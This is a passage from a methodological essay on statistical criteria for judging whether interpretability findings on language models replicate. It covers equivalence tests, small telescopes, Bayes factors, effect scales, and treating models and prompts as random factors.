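Held and Micheloud (2022), in *Design and Analysis of Replication Studies*, discuss an experiment by Pyc and Rawson on whether taking tests improves memory. The original had 36 participants and an effect of 0.40 (a correlation on a transformed scale), and the replication had 306 participants and an effect of 0.15. Both results were significant, with one-sided p-values of 0.011 and 0.004, so the replication succeeded by the significance criterion, but it failed by the sceptical p-value, which was 0.11. The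 replication effect was 0.38 times the original, above the 0.28 needed for significance but below the 0.66 needed for the sceptical p-value. The two estimates did not differ significantly (p = 0.18), so the replication also succeeded by the prediction interval criterion.

Such conflicts between significance and the sceptical p-value occurred in only six of the 143 pairs of studies that Held and colleagues examined. The two also agree in the steering example, where the sceptical p-value is about 0.002. The method is strictest when the original result was barely significant, because even overwhelming new evidence for a slightly smaller effect then counts as a failure. Held and colleagues concede that this may seem strange, but the method is meant to confirm the original discovery and doesn't pool the evidence from the two studies.

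The other method is the *replication Bayes factor*, which Verhagen and Wagenmakers proposed in *Bayesian tests to quantify the result of a replication attempt* (2014). It compares how well two hypotheses predict the new estimate. One is that there is no effect. The other is that the effect is what the original study indicated, including the original's uncertainty. With normally distributed estimates and no strong prior beliefs, the factor is

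(density of E₂ under a normal distribution with mean E₁ and variance SE₁² + SE₂²) / (density of E₂ under a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance SE₂²)

For the steering example this is about 500. The second team's result is 500 times as probable if the original study was right as it is if the vector does nothing. (Some papers turn the fraction upside down, so that small values favour the original.)

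With the standard errors divided by ten, the Bayes factor favours the original by more than 10²⁹⁰, even though the two estimates are now 16 standard errors apart. This is because the replication estimate is 40 standard errors from zero, so "no effect" fits even worse. The Bayes factor compares only these two hypotheses, and neither is that the effect is real but smaller. At this precision, any shift above about 7.5 points would favour the original, and so would a large enough shift in the wrong direction. *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* (Pawel and Held, 2020) solves the problem with wrong-direction shifts by ruling out effects of the opposite sign under the original's hypothesis.

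### What "the same size" means inside a network

All these calculations assume that 20 points and 12 points are amounts of the same thing. Suppose both studies measured the percentage of prompts on which the model shows some behaviour. Steering raised it from 50% to 70% in the original study and from 85% to 97% in the replication, which used another model.

| Scale | Original | Replication | Ratio |
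|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Increase relative to the starting rate | 40% | 14% | 0.35 |
| Share of the remaining distance to 100% | 40% | 80% | 2.0 |
| Change in log-odds | 0.85 | 1.74 | 2.1 |

The replication effect is about a third of the original in percentage points but about twice the original in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). Stahel recommends them for comparing probabilities because a rise from 50% to 60% seems about as important as one from 88% to 92%, and much less important than one from 88% to 98%. Log-odds are a sensible default for claims about what a vector does to a model, but somebody who wants to know how many more prompts the vector will affect needs percentage points.

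Interpretability researchers often measure logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities. If one word's logit is higher than another's by x, the first word is eˣ times as probable. A given logit difference therefore means the same probability ratio in every model, but the practical importance of a change in that difference depends on where it starts. Raising the difference from 0 to 1 takes the first word from 50% to 73% of the two words' combined probability, while raising it from 4 to 5 takes it from 98.2% to 99.3%. Models also divide text into pieces differently. If a name is one piece in one model and two in another, the next piece's logit is a score for the whole name in the first model but only for its first piece in the second.

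Patching studies often report a normalized score instead:

(F(patched) − F(corrupted)) / (F(clean) − F(corrupted))

The normalised patching score divides the change in logit difference caused by a patch by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. It is 0 if copying in the activation does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean behaviour. The score can mislead when the gap is small. Suppose patching a head raises the logit difference by 1.5 in a model where the clean and corrupted runs differ by 3, and by 0.15 in a model where they differ by 0.2. The scores are 0.50 and 0.75, so the head seems more important in the second model. But the patch multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the incorrect one by 4.5 in the first model and by only 1.16 in the second, which can barely do the task.

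Dividing each effect by the standard deviation of the scores, as psychologists do, doesn't help much. Suppose steering shifts a score by 20 points in both studies, but the scores have a standard deviation of 40 on the original's prompts and 80 on the replication's. The standardized effects are then 0.5 and 0.25, so the replication seems to have lost half the effect because its prompts were more varied. Stahel warns against comparing standardized effects between studies, and against the correlations that many replication projects use. He recommends dividing the difference between the two studies' effects by one common standard deviation.

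Even on an agreed scale, the size of the effect depends on the strength of the intervention. A researcher who steers a model adds a vector multiplied by some number, and a larger number usually produces a larger shift, up to a point. The same number can be a strong intervention in one model and a weak one in another. A vector of length 8 is 40% as long as the activations it changes if their typical length is 20, but 4% if their typical length is 200. Ablation and patching also vary in strength, even though the researcher doesn't set it with a number. Setting a head's activation to zero may change it more than setting it to its average does, and patching has a larger effect when the two prompts differ more. If a team replicating a steering result can choose the strength after seeing its own results, it can probably raise the ratio of its effect to the original effect from 0.6 to 1.0.

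### Making sizes comparable

The easiest remedy is to report the behaviour before and after the intervention in each model, and to give both absolute and relative effects. Readers can then see that a quadrupled rate went from 0.1% to 0.4%, or that a normalized score of 0.75 reflects a very small absolute effect. The two kinds of effect can support different conclusions, as in the table of scales, so the replication team has to choose in advance which one counts, based on what the original claim was about.

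A *dose-response curve* plots the size of the effect against the strength of the intervention. Suppose the original team finds shifts of 6, 12, 20 and 24 points at strengths 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the second team finds the same four shifts at strengths 2, 4, 8 and 16. If both teams report only strength 4, they get 20 and 12 points. The full curves show that the second model responds in the same way but needs twice the strength, perhaps because its activation vectors are twice as long. If the second curve had levelled off at 12 points, no strength would have reproduced the original 20-point shift, and the smaller effect would have been a real difference between the models. Researchers can draw similar curves for ablation by multiplying a component's activation by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

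Comparing curves leaves some room for wishful thinking, because researchers can stretch many rising curves with only three or four points until they match. It is safer to fix the conversion between the two strength scales beforehand, for example by setting each strength as a fraction of the average length of the model's activations. Equal fractions still may not mean equal strength, because a model may be more sensitive in some directions than in others.

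The third option is to compare the effect with that of a fixed baseline intervention in the same model. For steering, the baseline could be a written instruction to behave in the desired way. If the vector shifts behaviour by 20 points in the first model and 12 in the second, and the instruction shifts it by 40 and 24, the vector is half as effective as the instruction in both. The second model may be harder to change in general, which would explain the vector's smaller effect. It could also just be worse at following instructions, which has nothing to do with the vector. Using vectors made from shuffled prompts as the baseline avoids that problem, but their average effect may be close to zero, so we would again be dividing by a tiny number.

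Of the three, the dose-response curve is probably the most useful for interventions whose strength can vary. It can show whether a replication got a smaller result because it used a weaker setting or because the effect itself is weaker, and the extra runs take little work compared with finding the vector or circuit. The starting rates should accompany the curve in any case, since reporting them takes no extra work.

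### When to compare sizes, and when only order

Comparing effect sizes works best when the replication changes only the prompts and keeps the same model, metric and intervention strength. A ratio of 0.6 with a narrow interval then means the effect depends on the prompts. Models with the same architecture that differ only in their random initialization are probably similar enough to compare too, provided the researchers check the baseline rates and the typical length of the activations.

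When the original and the replication use different models, a claim will usually have to rest on the sign or rank order of the effects, unless the teams have put them on a common scale. Errington and colleagues' cancer experiments show that rank order can partly replicate even when effect sizes don't. The median replication effect was 85% smaller than the median original, but effects that were larger in the original experiments still tended to be larger in the replications, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Rank order also stays the same when a model's results are converted from percentages to log-odds, provided all the effects in that model start from the same rate.

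Comparing rank order requires the two studies to have matching items to rank. Rankings of attention heads can't be compared across models, because head 5 in one model has no counterpart in another. Studies can compare rankings of ten steering vectors for the same ten behaviours, if both teams make the vectors in the same way, or rankings of prompt types by how strongly an ablation affects them. The list also has to be long enough that the orders are unlikely to match by chance. The probability of a chance match is one in 24 for four items and about one in 3.6 million for ten.

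## Equivalence tests and small telescopes: how small an effect counts as failure

Researchers need a threshold to judge from the ratio between two effects whether a replication succeeded. A steering vector that keeps 0.6 of its original effect may still be useful, and one that keeps 0.05 probably isn't. The threshold is called the *smallest effect size of interest*, meaning the smallest effect that would still matter for the claim, and researchers should set it before they see the results. They can then run an *equivalence test*, which can show that an effect, or the difference between two effects, lies within a stated margin of zero.

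A non-significant result can't show this, because it may only mean that the study was imprecise.

### Two one-sided tests

The standard equivalence test comes from drug research, where it can show that a cheaper treatment works about as well as an established one. It consists of two ordinary tests against values other than zero. For an estimate E with standard error SE, the steps are:

1. Choose a margin Δ, so that effects between −Δ and Δ are too small to matter.
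2. Test whether the true effect is above −Δ. With large samples, this succeeds at the 5% level if (E + Δ)/SE is more than 1.645.
3. Test whether the true effect is below Δ. This succeeds if (E − Δ)/SE is less than −1.645.
4. If both tests succeed, conclude that the effect lies between −Δ and Δ.

The equivalence test passes if the 90% confidence interval, E ± 1.645 × SE, lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error rate.

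In an example from the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, researchers have some participants carry heavy boxes to tire them, and want to show that this doesn't also change their mood. With 15 people in each group, the tired group scores 4.55 for positive mood and the other group 4.87. The difference of −0.32 isn't significant (p = 0.42), so the researchers write that mood did not differ. But if differences under half a point don't matter and larger ones do, the study is inconclusive. The 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, which rules out that carrying the boxes raised mood by half a point, but not that it lowered mood by that much.

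With 200 people in each group and the same averages, the interval would run from −0.498 to −0.142, which just fits inside the equivalence bounds. The difference would now also be significant (p = 0.003). Carrying boxes would lower mood, but by too little to matter. Interpretability researchers who use thousands of prompts should expect this combination often.

### Negligible, alike, or large enough

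Researchers can use the same arithmetic for three claims about a replication, and a result can support one without supporting the others. Suppose the steering teams agreed in advance that a shift of less than 5 points would not matter.

| Claim | What the data must show | Steering example |
|---|---|---|
| The replication effect is negligible | 90% interval for E₂ inside ±5 | Not shown (7.1 to 16.9) |
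| The two effects are alike | 90% interval for E₂ − E₁ inside ±5 | Not shown (−16.2 to 0.2) |
| The replication effect exceeds a minimum | Lower end of the 90% interval for E₂ above 5 | Shown (7.1) |

The replication therefore found a shift large enough to matter, but it doesn't show that this shift is as large as the original. The two could differ by anything from almost nothing to 16 points.

More prompts in the replication would not have helped with that. The original's standard error of 4 points by itself makes the interval for the difference at least ±6.6 points, which is too wide to fit inside ±5. A second team should do this calculation before promising to show that two effects match.

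If both standard errors were a tenth as large, the interval for the difference would run from −8.8 to −7.2, and the two effects would clearly differ by more than the 5-point margin. If the replication had been that precise but found 18.9 points, the interval would run from −1.9 to −0.3, and the effects would count as alike, even though 18.9 falls outside the prediction interval. More data makes the verdict of an equivalence test more certain, but the verdict itself depends on whether the true difference is more than 5 points.

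It is often acceptable for a replication to find a larger effect than the original. The team can then drop the upper half of the likeness test and check only that the replication's effect is no more than 5 points smaller than the original. Drug researchers call this a *non-inferiority* test. The steering replication doesn't pass it either, because its effect could be as much as 16 points smaller.

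Statisticians call the test in the last row of the table a *minimum-effect test*. It addresses the problem that almost any intervention on a network has some effect. Psychologists have the same problem in large surveys, where many variables correlate slightly for uninteresting reasons. According to *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, some have suggested testing correlations against 0.1 instead of zero. The test needs more data, but prompts are easy to add. In the steering example, a shift must reach 5.9 points to be significantly different from zero and 9.9 to pass the minimum-effect test. If more prompts reduce the standard error to 0.3, these thresholds fall to 0.6 and 5.5, though the second can never fall below 5.

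### Two non-significant results are not a replicated null

Some interpretability papers report that an effect is absent, for example that removing a head leaves a behaviour unchanged. A second team that also gets a non-significant result may want to say that the null finding has replicated.

Suppose removing the head lowers accuracy by 3 points in both studies, with a standard error of 4 in each. Neither result is significant, but each 90% interval runs from a loss of 9.6 points to a gain of 3.6, so the head could still matter a good deal. Both studies are inconclusive, so the second has not replicated a finding of no effect.

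A rule that counts two non-significant results as success also rewards bad replications, because a team can nearly always get a non-significant result by collecting very little data. Nothing limits how often the rule is wrong, either. If two studies each have a 20% chance of detecting a real effect, both will miss it 64% of the time. If both studies instead have to pass an equivalence test at the 5% level, then when the true effect is outside the margin, both will pass at most 0.25% of the time.

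Errington and colleagues' cancer project used the lenient rule as one of its criteria for 15 null results, and 11 counted as successes. Under an equivalence test with a generous margin of 0.74 standard deviations, only four of the 15 succeed. Reaching 11 would take a margin of more than two standard deviations. In one of the 11 earlier successes, the original and replication estimates were both outside the 0.74 margin and were non-significant only because the studies were tiny.

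One experiment in the project had the opposite problem. Its samples, 514 in the original and 1,153 in the replication, were large enough to show that the effects were not exactly zero, although they were well within the margin. This result contradicts the null finding under a test for an effect of exactly zero but supports it under an equivalence test. Null claims about networks will usually have the same problem, because removing an attention head usually has at least a small effect.

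### How studies of models have set their margins

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) avoided choosing a margin when testing whether language models can report changes to their own activations. Ferrara altered the activations in one layer, asked the model whether anything in its computation had changed, and compared the answers with those from sham runs that left the activations alone. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a run with a real alteration scores higher for "something changed" than a sham run, so 0.5 means guessing.

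Across 11,216 pairs of runs from two models, AUROC was 0.5007. A related measure of discrimination had a 95% interval that excluded chance, so a significance test would have concluded that the models could introspect. Ferrara instead ran the equivalence test backwards, to find the smallest margin that it would pass:

smallest margin = (AUROC − 0.5) + 1.645 × SE

The calculation gave 0.11 percentage points of AUROC at the 5% level and 0.15 points at p < 0.0001. An advantage of that size is about one more correct comparison per thousand, and Ferrara argues that no monitoring scheme could use it. The same calculation for the similarity of the two steering effects gave 16.2 points.

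This approach lets readers apply their own margins, so nobody can accuse the researcher of having picked a convenient one. Readers still have to judge how large an effect matters, but that is easy when the bound is one comparison in a thousand. Ferrara also showed that the experiment could have detected introspection. A model that Ferrara had trained to report such alterations got all 200 of its test runs right, half of them altered and half sham. Without a check like this, an equivalence test may pass only because the experiment can't detect the effect.

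The bound's weakness is that it covers only sampling error. Ferrara dropped pairs containing answers that did not follow the requested format. Treating those answers as reporting nothing moves the discrimination estimate by 32 times its own size and reverses its sign. Ferrara discloses this and takes it as a further reason not to read the estimate as introspection. But the 0.11-point bound also holds for only one way of scoring, and the uncertainty about how to score is much larger.

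*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) uses a fixed margin. The paper measures how well a probe on a model's activations predicts the model's errors, beyond what the model's confidence already predicts. The scores are correlations, and Carmichael treats about 0.21 and above as healthy and 0.15 and below as too weak to count. The probes were linear and might have been too simple to find the signal in the weak models, so Carmichael compared them with matched nonlinear probes in ten models and found the two kinds equivalent within ±0.03.

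A margin of 0.03 is defensible because it is half the distance between the two thresholds, too little to move a model from weak to healthy. But the result depends on how the probes are trained. When Carmichael tuned the nonlinear probes, they beat the linear ones by more than 0.03 in six of the seven stronger models, and by 0.067 in one. The two kinds of probe may be equivalent with matched settings, but probably not when each is tuned for its best performance.

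Carmichael's main conclusion still holds, because even the tuned probes reached only 0.172 in the weak models. To answer the critic, the paper needed to show that no probe lifts those models above 0.21. That claim is weaker than equivalence within 0.03, but more relevant to the criticism.

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) steered models towards and away from harmful tool calls, such as filtering out job candidates from poor neighbourhoods. They derived each steering vector twice, once from labels of the model's own responses and once from labels of a compressed copy's responses, and compared the effects. None of the differences was significant, and they rightly declined to call this equivalence. A reviewer then suggested a margin of ±7 percentage points, and all five comparisons passed an equivalence test with that margin.

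Bonás and colleagues describe the test as exploratory because they set the margin after seeing the results and nothing independent supports it. They already knew that the widest of the five intervals reached 5.5 points, so the test was certain to pass with any larger margin.

The importance of a seven-point difference also depends on the model. In Qwen3.5-9B, steering raised the rate of harmful calls by about 77 points, so a difference of 7 is minor. In Ministral-3-8B, the vectors changed the rate by only about 6 points in either direction, so a vector that did nothing would have been within 7 points of one that worked. Ferrara's approach is more useful here. The intervals for Ministral show that the two versions differ by at most 3.4 points when steering towards harmful calls, which is about half of the effect, and by at most 1.1 points when steering away, which is about a fifth.

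A null result is easier to interpret when it can be compared with a known effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), which studies AI judges rather than model internals, compared the scores that successive versions of a model gave to research proposals. In two model families, the average score moved by about 0.3 standard deviations. To test whether this gap arose because the versions knew different things, Zhang and Yang gave both the same facts. This changed the gap by 0.06 standard deviations, which wasn't significant, and their equivalence test excluded changes of 0.143 or more. The facts therefore account for less than half of the gap, a conclusion that doesn't depend on how small an effect must be to count as negligible.

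### Where a margin for a model internal could come from

If a finding has a practical use, researchers can base the equivalence margin on the smallest effect that matters for that use. A company that steers a model away from harmful tool calls and handles a million risky requests will care about a change of 0.1 percentage points, because that is a thousand requests. Most claims about attention heads and directions have no such use yet.

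The margin can also be based on the effect of meaningless interventions in the same model. Bonás and colleagues added three random directions at the same layer and strength as their steering vectors. In Ministral-3-8B, these changed the rate of harmful calls by at most 0.6 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, at the strength chosen for increasing harmful calls, all three lowered the rate by 10 to 15 points. A margin of 5 points would be generous in Ministral but far too small in Llama, where a random vector's effect would usually exceed it. Three directions are too few to set a margin, but testing a hundred would not be hard.

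For probes, the counterpart is how much the score changes when researchers retrain the same probe from a different random start. In Carmichael's main comparison of 14 models, the standard deviation between restarts ranged from 0.001 to 0.032. The margin of 0.03 is about one standard deviation for the noisiest models and many for the steadiest, so using it for all of them is again a compromise.

The wording of a claim can also imply a margin. If a paper calls a head the main source of a behaviour, removing the head should reduce the behaviour by more than half, at least if other heads don't compensate. A replication with a reduction of only a tenth would refute that claim, even if the reduction is highly statistically significant and useful to somebody.

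The margin should probably be at least as large as the effect of meaningless interventions, since a smaller effect is no evidence for the claim. The intended use of the finding or the wording of the claim can justify a larger margin. This works best if the original team states the margin in its paper. Otherwise the second team has to choose one, and the original team can dispute it after seeing the results.

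### Small telescopes

*Small telescopes* (Simonsohn, 2015) avoids that dispute by basing the margin on the original study's precision. Suppose an astronomer with a small telescope reports a new planet, and a much larger telescope then shows that anything in that spot would be too faint for the small one to detect. There may still be something there, but the astronomer's observation isn't evidence of it.

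The method sets the limit at the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, an estimate is significant in the expected direction if it is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. A third of all estimates are at least 0.44 standard errors above the true effect. The true effect that gives a 33% chance is therefore 1.96 − 0.44 = 1.52 standard errors:

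bar = 1.52 × SE₁

The replication counts as a failure if its estimate is significantly below this bar, by a one-sided test:

(E₂ − 1.52 × SE₁) / SE₂ < −1.645

In the steering example, the bar is 6.1 points. The replication's 12-point shift is above it, so the original claim stands. A shift below 1.1 points would have been a failure. A shift between 1.1 and 5.9 points would have been neither significantly above zero nor significantly below the bar, so the study would have been too noisy to tell. The significance criterion would have counted any shift below 5.9 points as a failure. *Small telescopes* lists distinguishing uninformative failures from informative ones as the first benefit of its approach.

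Simonsohn recommends giving the replication 2.5 times the original's sample so that, if the true effect is zero, the replication will usually show that it is below the bar. The larger sample makes the replication's standard error smaller by a factor of √2.5, or 1.58, so the bar moves from 1.52 of the original's standard errors above zero to 1.52 × 1.58 = 2.40 of the replication's. The estimate has to be at least 1.645 standard errors below the bar, which means no more than 0.76 above zero. If the true effect is zero, this happens 78% of the time, close to the 80% that researchers usually aim for. The calculation doesn't use the original's effect size, so an inflated original estimate doesn't affect the recommended sample size.

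The second steering team's standard error of 3 corresponds to a sample about 1.8 times as large as the original's. If the vector had done nothing, the replication would have failed to show this about a third of the time.

FORRT's *Execution of Replications* calls an 80% chance too low for a replication and recommends 4.5 times the original sample, for a 95% chance. Its example uses three studies with a total of 793 participants and an average correlation of −0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to −0.01. Showing that the true correlation lies outside that interval would take 108,218 participants, while the small-telescopes test requires 3,569. But the example assumes that the original test was one-tailed, which lowers the threshold to about 1.2 standard errors. By the calculation above, 4.5 times the sample gives only about an 82% chance with that threshold.

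The choice of 33% is a convention. With 50%, the bar in the steering example would be 7.8 points instead of 6.1. A more serious problem for interpretability is that the bar shrinks as the original study grows. If the first steering team had used 100 times as many prompts, its standard error would have been 0.4 and the bar 0.6 points. Here is how a replication that finds 12 points, and one that finds 1 point, would fare:

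| Standard errors | Replication's shift | Small telescopes | Test against a 5-point minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 12 points | Not a failure | Above the minimum |
| 4 and 3 | 1 point | Failure | Undecided |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 12 points | Not a failure | Above the minimum |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 1 point | Not a failure | Below the minimum |

A shift of 1 point counts as a failure when both studies are small but not when both are large, although with large studies we know far more precisely that the vector does almost nothing. If the original study used a huge set of prompts, its claim is almost impossible to refute. The method still does what Simonsohn designed it to do, since a study with that many prompts could have detected a shift of 1 point. But he designed it for original studies that were too small, and an interpretability study with 10,000 prompts can detect very small effects.

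FORRT also describes the alternative in the last column, a one-sided test of the replication against a smallest effect size of interest. If the effect is significantly below that value, the claim has failed for anyone who accepts that value. This criterion is better for studies with many prompts, although it brings back the argument about how to choose the value.

### Thirteen criteria, one set of replications

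Tyner and colleagues applied small telescopes and 12 other criteria to the SCORE project's replications of 164 papers. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. Some counts in the table are fractions because a paper with several claims can succeed in part.

| Criterion | Success means | Papers | Rate |
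|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | The two studies pooled give a significant effect in the original direction | 114.5 of 153 | 74.8% |
| Small telescopes | The replication is not significantly below the bar | 108.8 of 157 | 69.3% |
| Bayesian meta-analysis | The pooled data give at least moderate evidence of an effect | 90.3 of 153 | 59.0% |
| Prediction interval | The replication estimate is inside it | 78.4 of 153 | 51.2% |
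| Subjective interpretation | The replication team or a coordinator judges it a success | 78.4 of 153 | 51.2% |
| Replication Bayes factor | The new data favour the original's effect over no effect | 75.8 of 153 | 49.5% |
| Significance | The replication is significant in the original direction | 80.8 of 164 | 49.3% |
| Sceptical p-value | The replication conflicts with a sceptic's prior belief | 64.2 of 132 | 48.6% |
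| Correspondence test | The two effects are alike within a margin | 48.4 of 108 | 44.8% |
| Sum of p-values | The two one-sided p-values add up to less than 0.035 | 55.9 of 133 | 42.0% |
| Original's confidence interval | It contains the replication estimate | 60.6 of 157 | 38.6% |
| Bayes factor | The replication alone favours an effect by more than 10 to 1 | 55.7 of 157 | 35.5% |
| Replication's confidence interval | It contains the original estimate | 44.8 of 157 | 28.6% |

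Meta-analysis gives the highest success rate because it counts the original evidence again. SCORE selected only positive results, so each pooled estimate includes an original study that found an effect. If the second steering team had found a shift of exactly zero, the pooled estimate would still have been 7.2 points with a standard error of 2.4, which is significant, so the replication would have counted as a success. Tyner and colleagues suggest that such measures may be useful only when we can safely assume that the original results weren't selected for being positive.

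Small telescopes has a high success rate because it counts a replication as successful unless the replication shows that the effect is too small. The significance criterion counts a replication as successful only if it shows that there is an effect. An inconclusive replication therefore succeeds under small telescopes but fails under the significance criterion, as does one that finds a small effect close to the cutoff for "too small". In SCORE, the success rates under the two criteria differed by 20 percentage points.

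Criteria that compare the original and replication estimates gave some of the lowest success rates, because the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications. Replications that found a much larger effect than the original also fail these criteria, but they were a minority, since about 80% of the papers had a smaller effect in the replication.

The strictness of the threshold matters too. The Bayes factor and the significance criterion both use the replication alone, but odds of 10 to 1 are harder to reach than p < 0.05. The replication Bayes factor only has to favor the original finding, and the share of papers that passed it was 14 percentage points higher than for the ordinary Bayes factor.

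The variation also arises partly because the criteria cover different papers. The correspondence test, which combines a test for a difference with an equivalence test, covered only 108 of the 164. It has four possible outcomes, and the steering example can illustrate three of them with a margin of 5 points. Effects of 20 and 12 with standard errors of 4 and 3 are *indeterminate*, because the data show neither that they differ nor that they are alike within the margin. If the standard errors were a tenth as large, the same effects would be *different*, and effects of 20 and 18.9 would be *trivially different*. The fourth outcome, *equivalent*, means that the effects are alike within the margin and not significantly different. Tyner and colleagues counted the equivalent and trivially different pairs as successes and left out the indeterminate ones, so the rate of 44.8% describes only the pairs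 precise enough to give an answer.

The criteria also give different verdicts on individual papers. Across pairs of criteria, the median correlation between verdicts was 0.51. The three interval checks correlated at 0.60 to 0.74 with one another, but typically at about 0.35 with the other criteria.

The criteria could easily disagree more in interpretability, because large prompt sets make some of them easier to pass and others harder. With standard errors of 0.4 and 0.3, the steering replication passes on significance, meta-analysis and small telescopes by very large margins, but fails all three interval checks and the correspondence test. FORRT advises replication teams to preregister which results will count as success and which as failure. A team that chose its criterion after seeing SCORE's data could have reported that three-quarters of the papers replicated, or that fewer than three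 in ten did.

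## Prompts, training runs and models: what the sample is

Nearly all of these criteria use a standard error, which depends on what the researchers count as an observation. A team that tests a steering vector in one model on 10,000 prompts has a sample of 10,000 for a claim about what the vector does to that model, but a sample of one for a claim about language models in general. The *unit of sampling* is whatever a study has several independent examples of, which may be prompts, training runs or models.

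Suppose researchers test M models on n prompts each. The true effect varies between models with standard deviation τ, and within a model the measured effect varies between prompts with standard deviation σ. As an estimate of the effect in models generally, the overall average has a standard error of

√(τ²/M + σ²/(Mn))

Adding prompts shrinks only the σ term, so with a single model the standard error can't fall below τ. Here are some designs with τ = 10 points and σ = 40 points:

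| Design | Total prompts | Standard error of the general effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 100 prompts | 100 | 10.8 |
| 1 model, 10,000 prompts | 10,000 | 10.0 |
| 10 models, 10 prompts each | 100 | 5.1 |
| 10 models, 1,000 prompts each | 10,000 | 3.2 |

Ten models with ten prompts each say more about models in general than one model with 10,000 prompts.

In the large-sample version of the steering example, the shifts were 20 and 12 points with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.3, and the replication fell outside the prediction interval. If the two teams used different models and τ is 10, that interval becomes

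20 ± 1.96 × √(0.4² + 0.3² + 10² + 10²) = 20 ± 27.7

and the replication is well inside it. Other criteria change too, and not all in the same direction:

| Criterion | Counting prompts | Counting models, with τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | Success (z = 40) | Failure (z = 1.2) |
| Prediction interval | Failure (19.0 to 21.0) | Success (−7.7 to 47.7) |
| Small telescopes | Not a failure | Not a failure |
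| Test against a 5-point minimum | Above the minimum | Undecided |

The success in the second row is weak evidence for the finding, because a replication that found no shift would also have passed. If each team had tested eight models, the interval would have run from 10.2 to 29.8 and such a replication would have failed.

The value of 10 for τ is invented, and neither team could have estimated it from its own data. The average from a single model combines the general effect with that model's peculiarities, and adding more prompts can't separate the two. An estimate from two models is very imprecise. Shifts of 20 and 12 points give a standard deviation of 5.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 to 180 (assuming effects are normally distributed across models). With ten models, the true τ is probably between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate, and with 25 models, between 0.8 and 1.4 times.

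The formula also assumes that a prompt's quirks don't carry over from one model to another. Researchers usually give every model the same prompts, and if some prompts are easy to steer in all of them, this adds an error that only more prompts can reduce. The prompts also need to be varied, since a thousand sentences from one template may amount to a sample of one template. Resampling the prompts, as some researchers do for circuits, measures the uncertainty from prompts but not from models.

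### From words to training runs

Psychologists first encountered this problem in studies of words, and Herbert Clark named it in his 1973 paper *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Suppose 40 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and read the nouns faster. An analysis that accounts only for variation among people supports a conclusion about how other people would read the same 40 words, but the psychologist wants a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. The analysis treats words as a *fixed* factor, as though these 40 were the only ones of interest, when it should treat them as a *random* factor, a sample from a larger set.

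Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for only one source of variation, people or words, gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. One-model studies can do even worse. If steering vectors of some kind have an average effect of zero across models, with τ = 10, then a team that tests one model on 10,000 prompts and treats the prompts as the sample will get a significant result 94% of the time. The effect in that model is real, but the result is a false positive as evidence about models in general. However, Forster and Dickinson also found that tests that allow for both sources are very conservative when one of the sources varies little.

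In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni extends the argument from words to other parts of a study. Psychologists usually treat the people in a study as a random factor, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they clearly intend to generalize over those too. Yarkoni argues that this can dramatically inflate false-positive rates. In interpretability, the factor that researchers most often fail to treat as random is the model.

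The philosopher Edouard Machery used the distinction to define replication in *What Is a Replication?* (2020). He describes a replication as an experiment that resamples the components of the original that are treated as random factors, and whose function is to assess whether the original experiment is reliable. If a steering claim treats prompts as random and the model as fixed, a study with new prompts is a replication, but a study with a new model is not. If the claim also treats models as random, a study that draws a new model is a replication too.

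Machery concludes that researchers should dissolve the long dispute over direct replications, which keep the original method, and conceptual ones, which test the same idea by another method. Matarese, in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, replies that the distinction is meaningful and that Machery offers only a "semantic shift". Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion: What Is a Replication?*, object that Machery's account is too restrictive about which generalizations replications can support and wrong about how random sampling relates to generalizability. Their objection matters for interpretability because researchers use the language models that companies and institutes happen to release, not a random sample. The two-level formula therefore depends on the assumption that the tested models resemble the untested ones, and knowing how the models were built may justify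 that assumption better than any sampling scheme. Machery's rule is still useful because it requires researchers to decide whether the model is a random factor before they choose a standard error.

Language researchers began to treat training runs as a sample around 2020. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies were between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate on ordinary test items, but their accuracy varied widely on a dataset designed to test whether they had learned to use syntax. The spread between runs depends on what researchers measure, so a team can't estimate τ from benchmark scores and use it for a claim about a mechanism.

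Those runs all started from a model that was already trained. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT from scratch 25 times. These runs differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data, and each took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's AI chips. Sellam and colleagues distinguish an *artifact*, one particular trained model, from the *procedure* that produced it. The original BERT was an unusual artifact in some respects. It beat all 25 new runs at recognizing duplicate questions and did worse than them at reading comprehension, though small differences in the training setup may explain part of this.

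They also offer a method, the *Multi-Bootstrap*, for estimating the uncertainty from both runs and test examples. Researchers draw 25 runs from the 25 with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. They draw test examples likewise and compute the average score, then repeat the process many times to see how much the average varies. To study an intervention, such as removing attention heads, they apply it to every run and compare each run with its unaltered version, which cancels differences in overall quality between runs.

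*PolyPythias* (2025) did something similar for the Pythia language models, adding 45 training runs to bring the total to ten at each of five sizes. Performance, internal representations and the course of training were largely stable across runs, with some exceptions. Ten runs are enough to estimate τ roughly, but that estimate covers only the variation between runs of one recipe. For a claim about language models in general, 25 BERTs are again close to a sample of one, since they share an architecture and a training set.

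### What could be the same in another model

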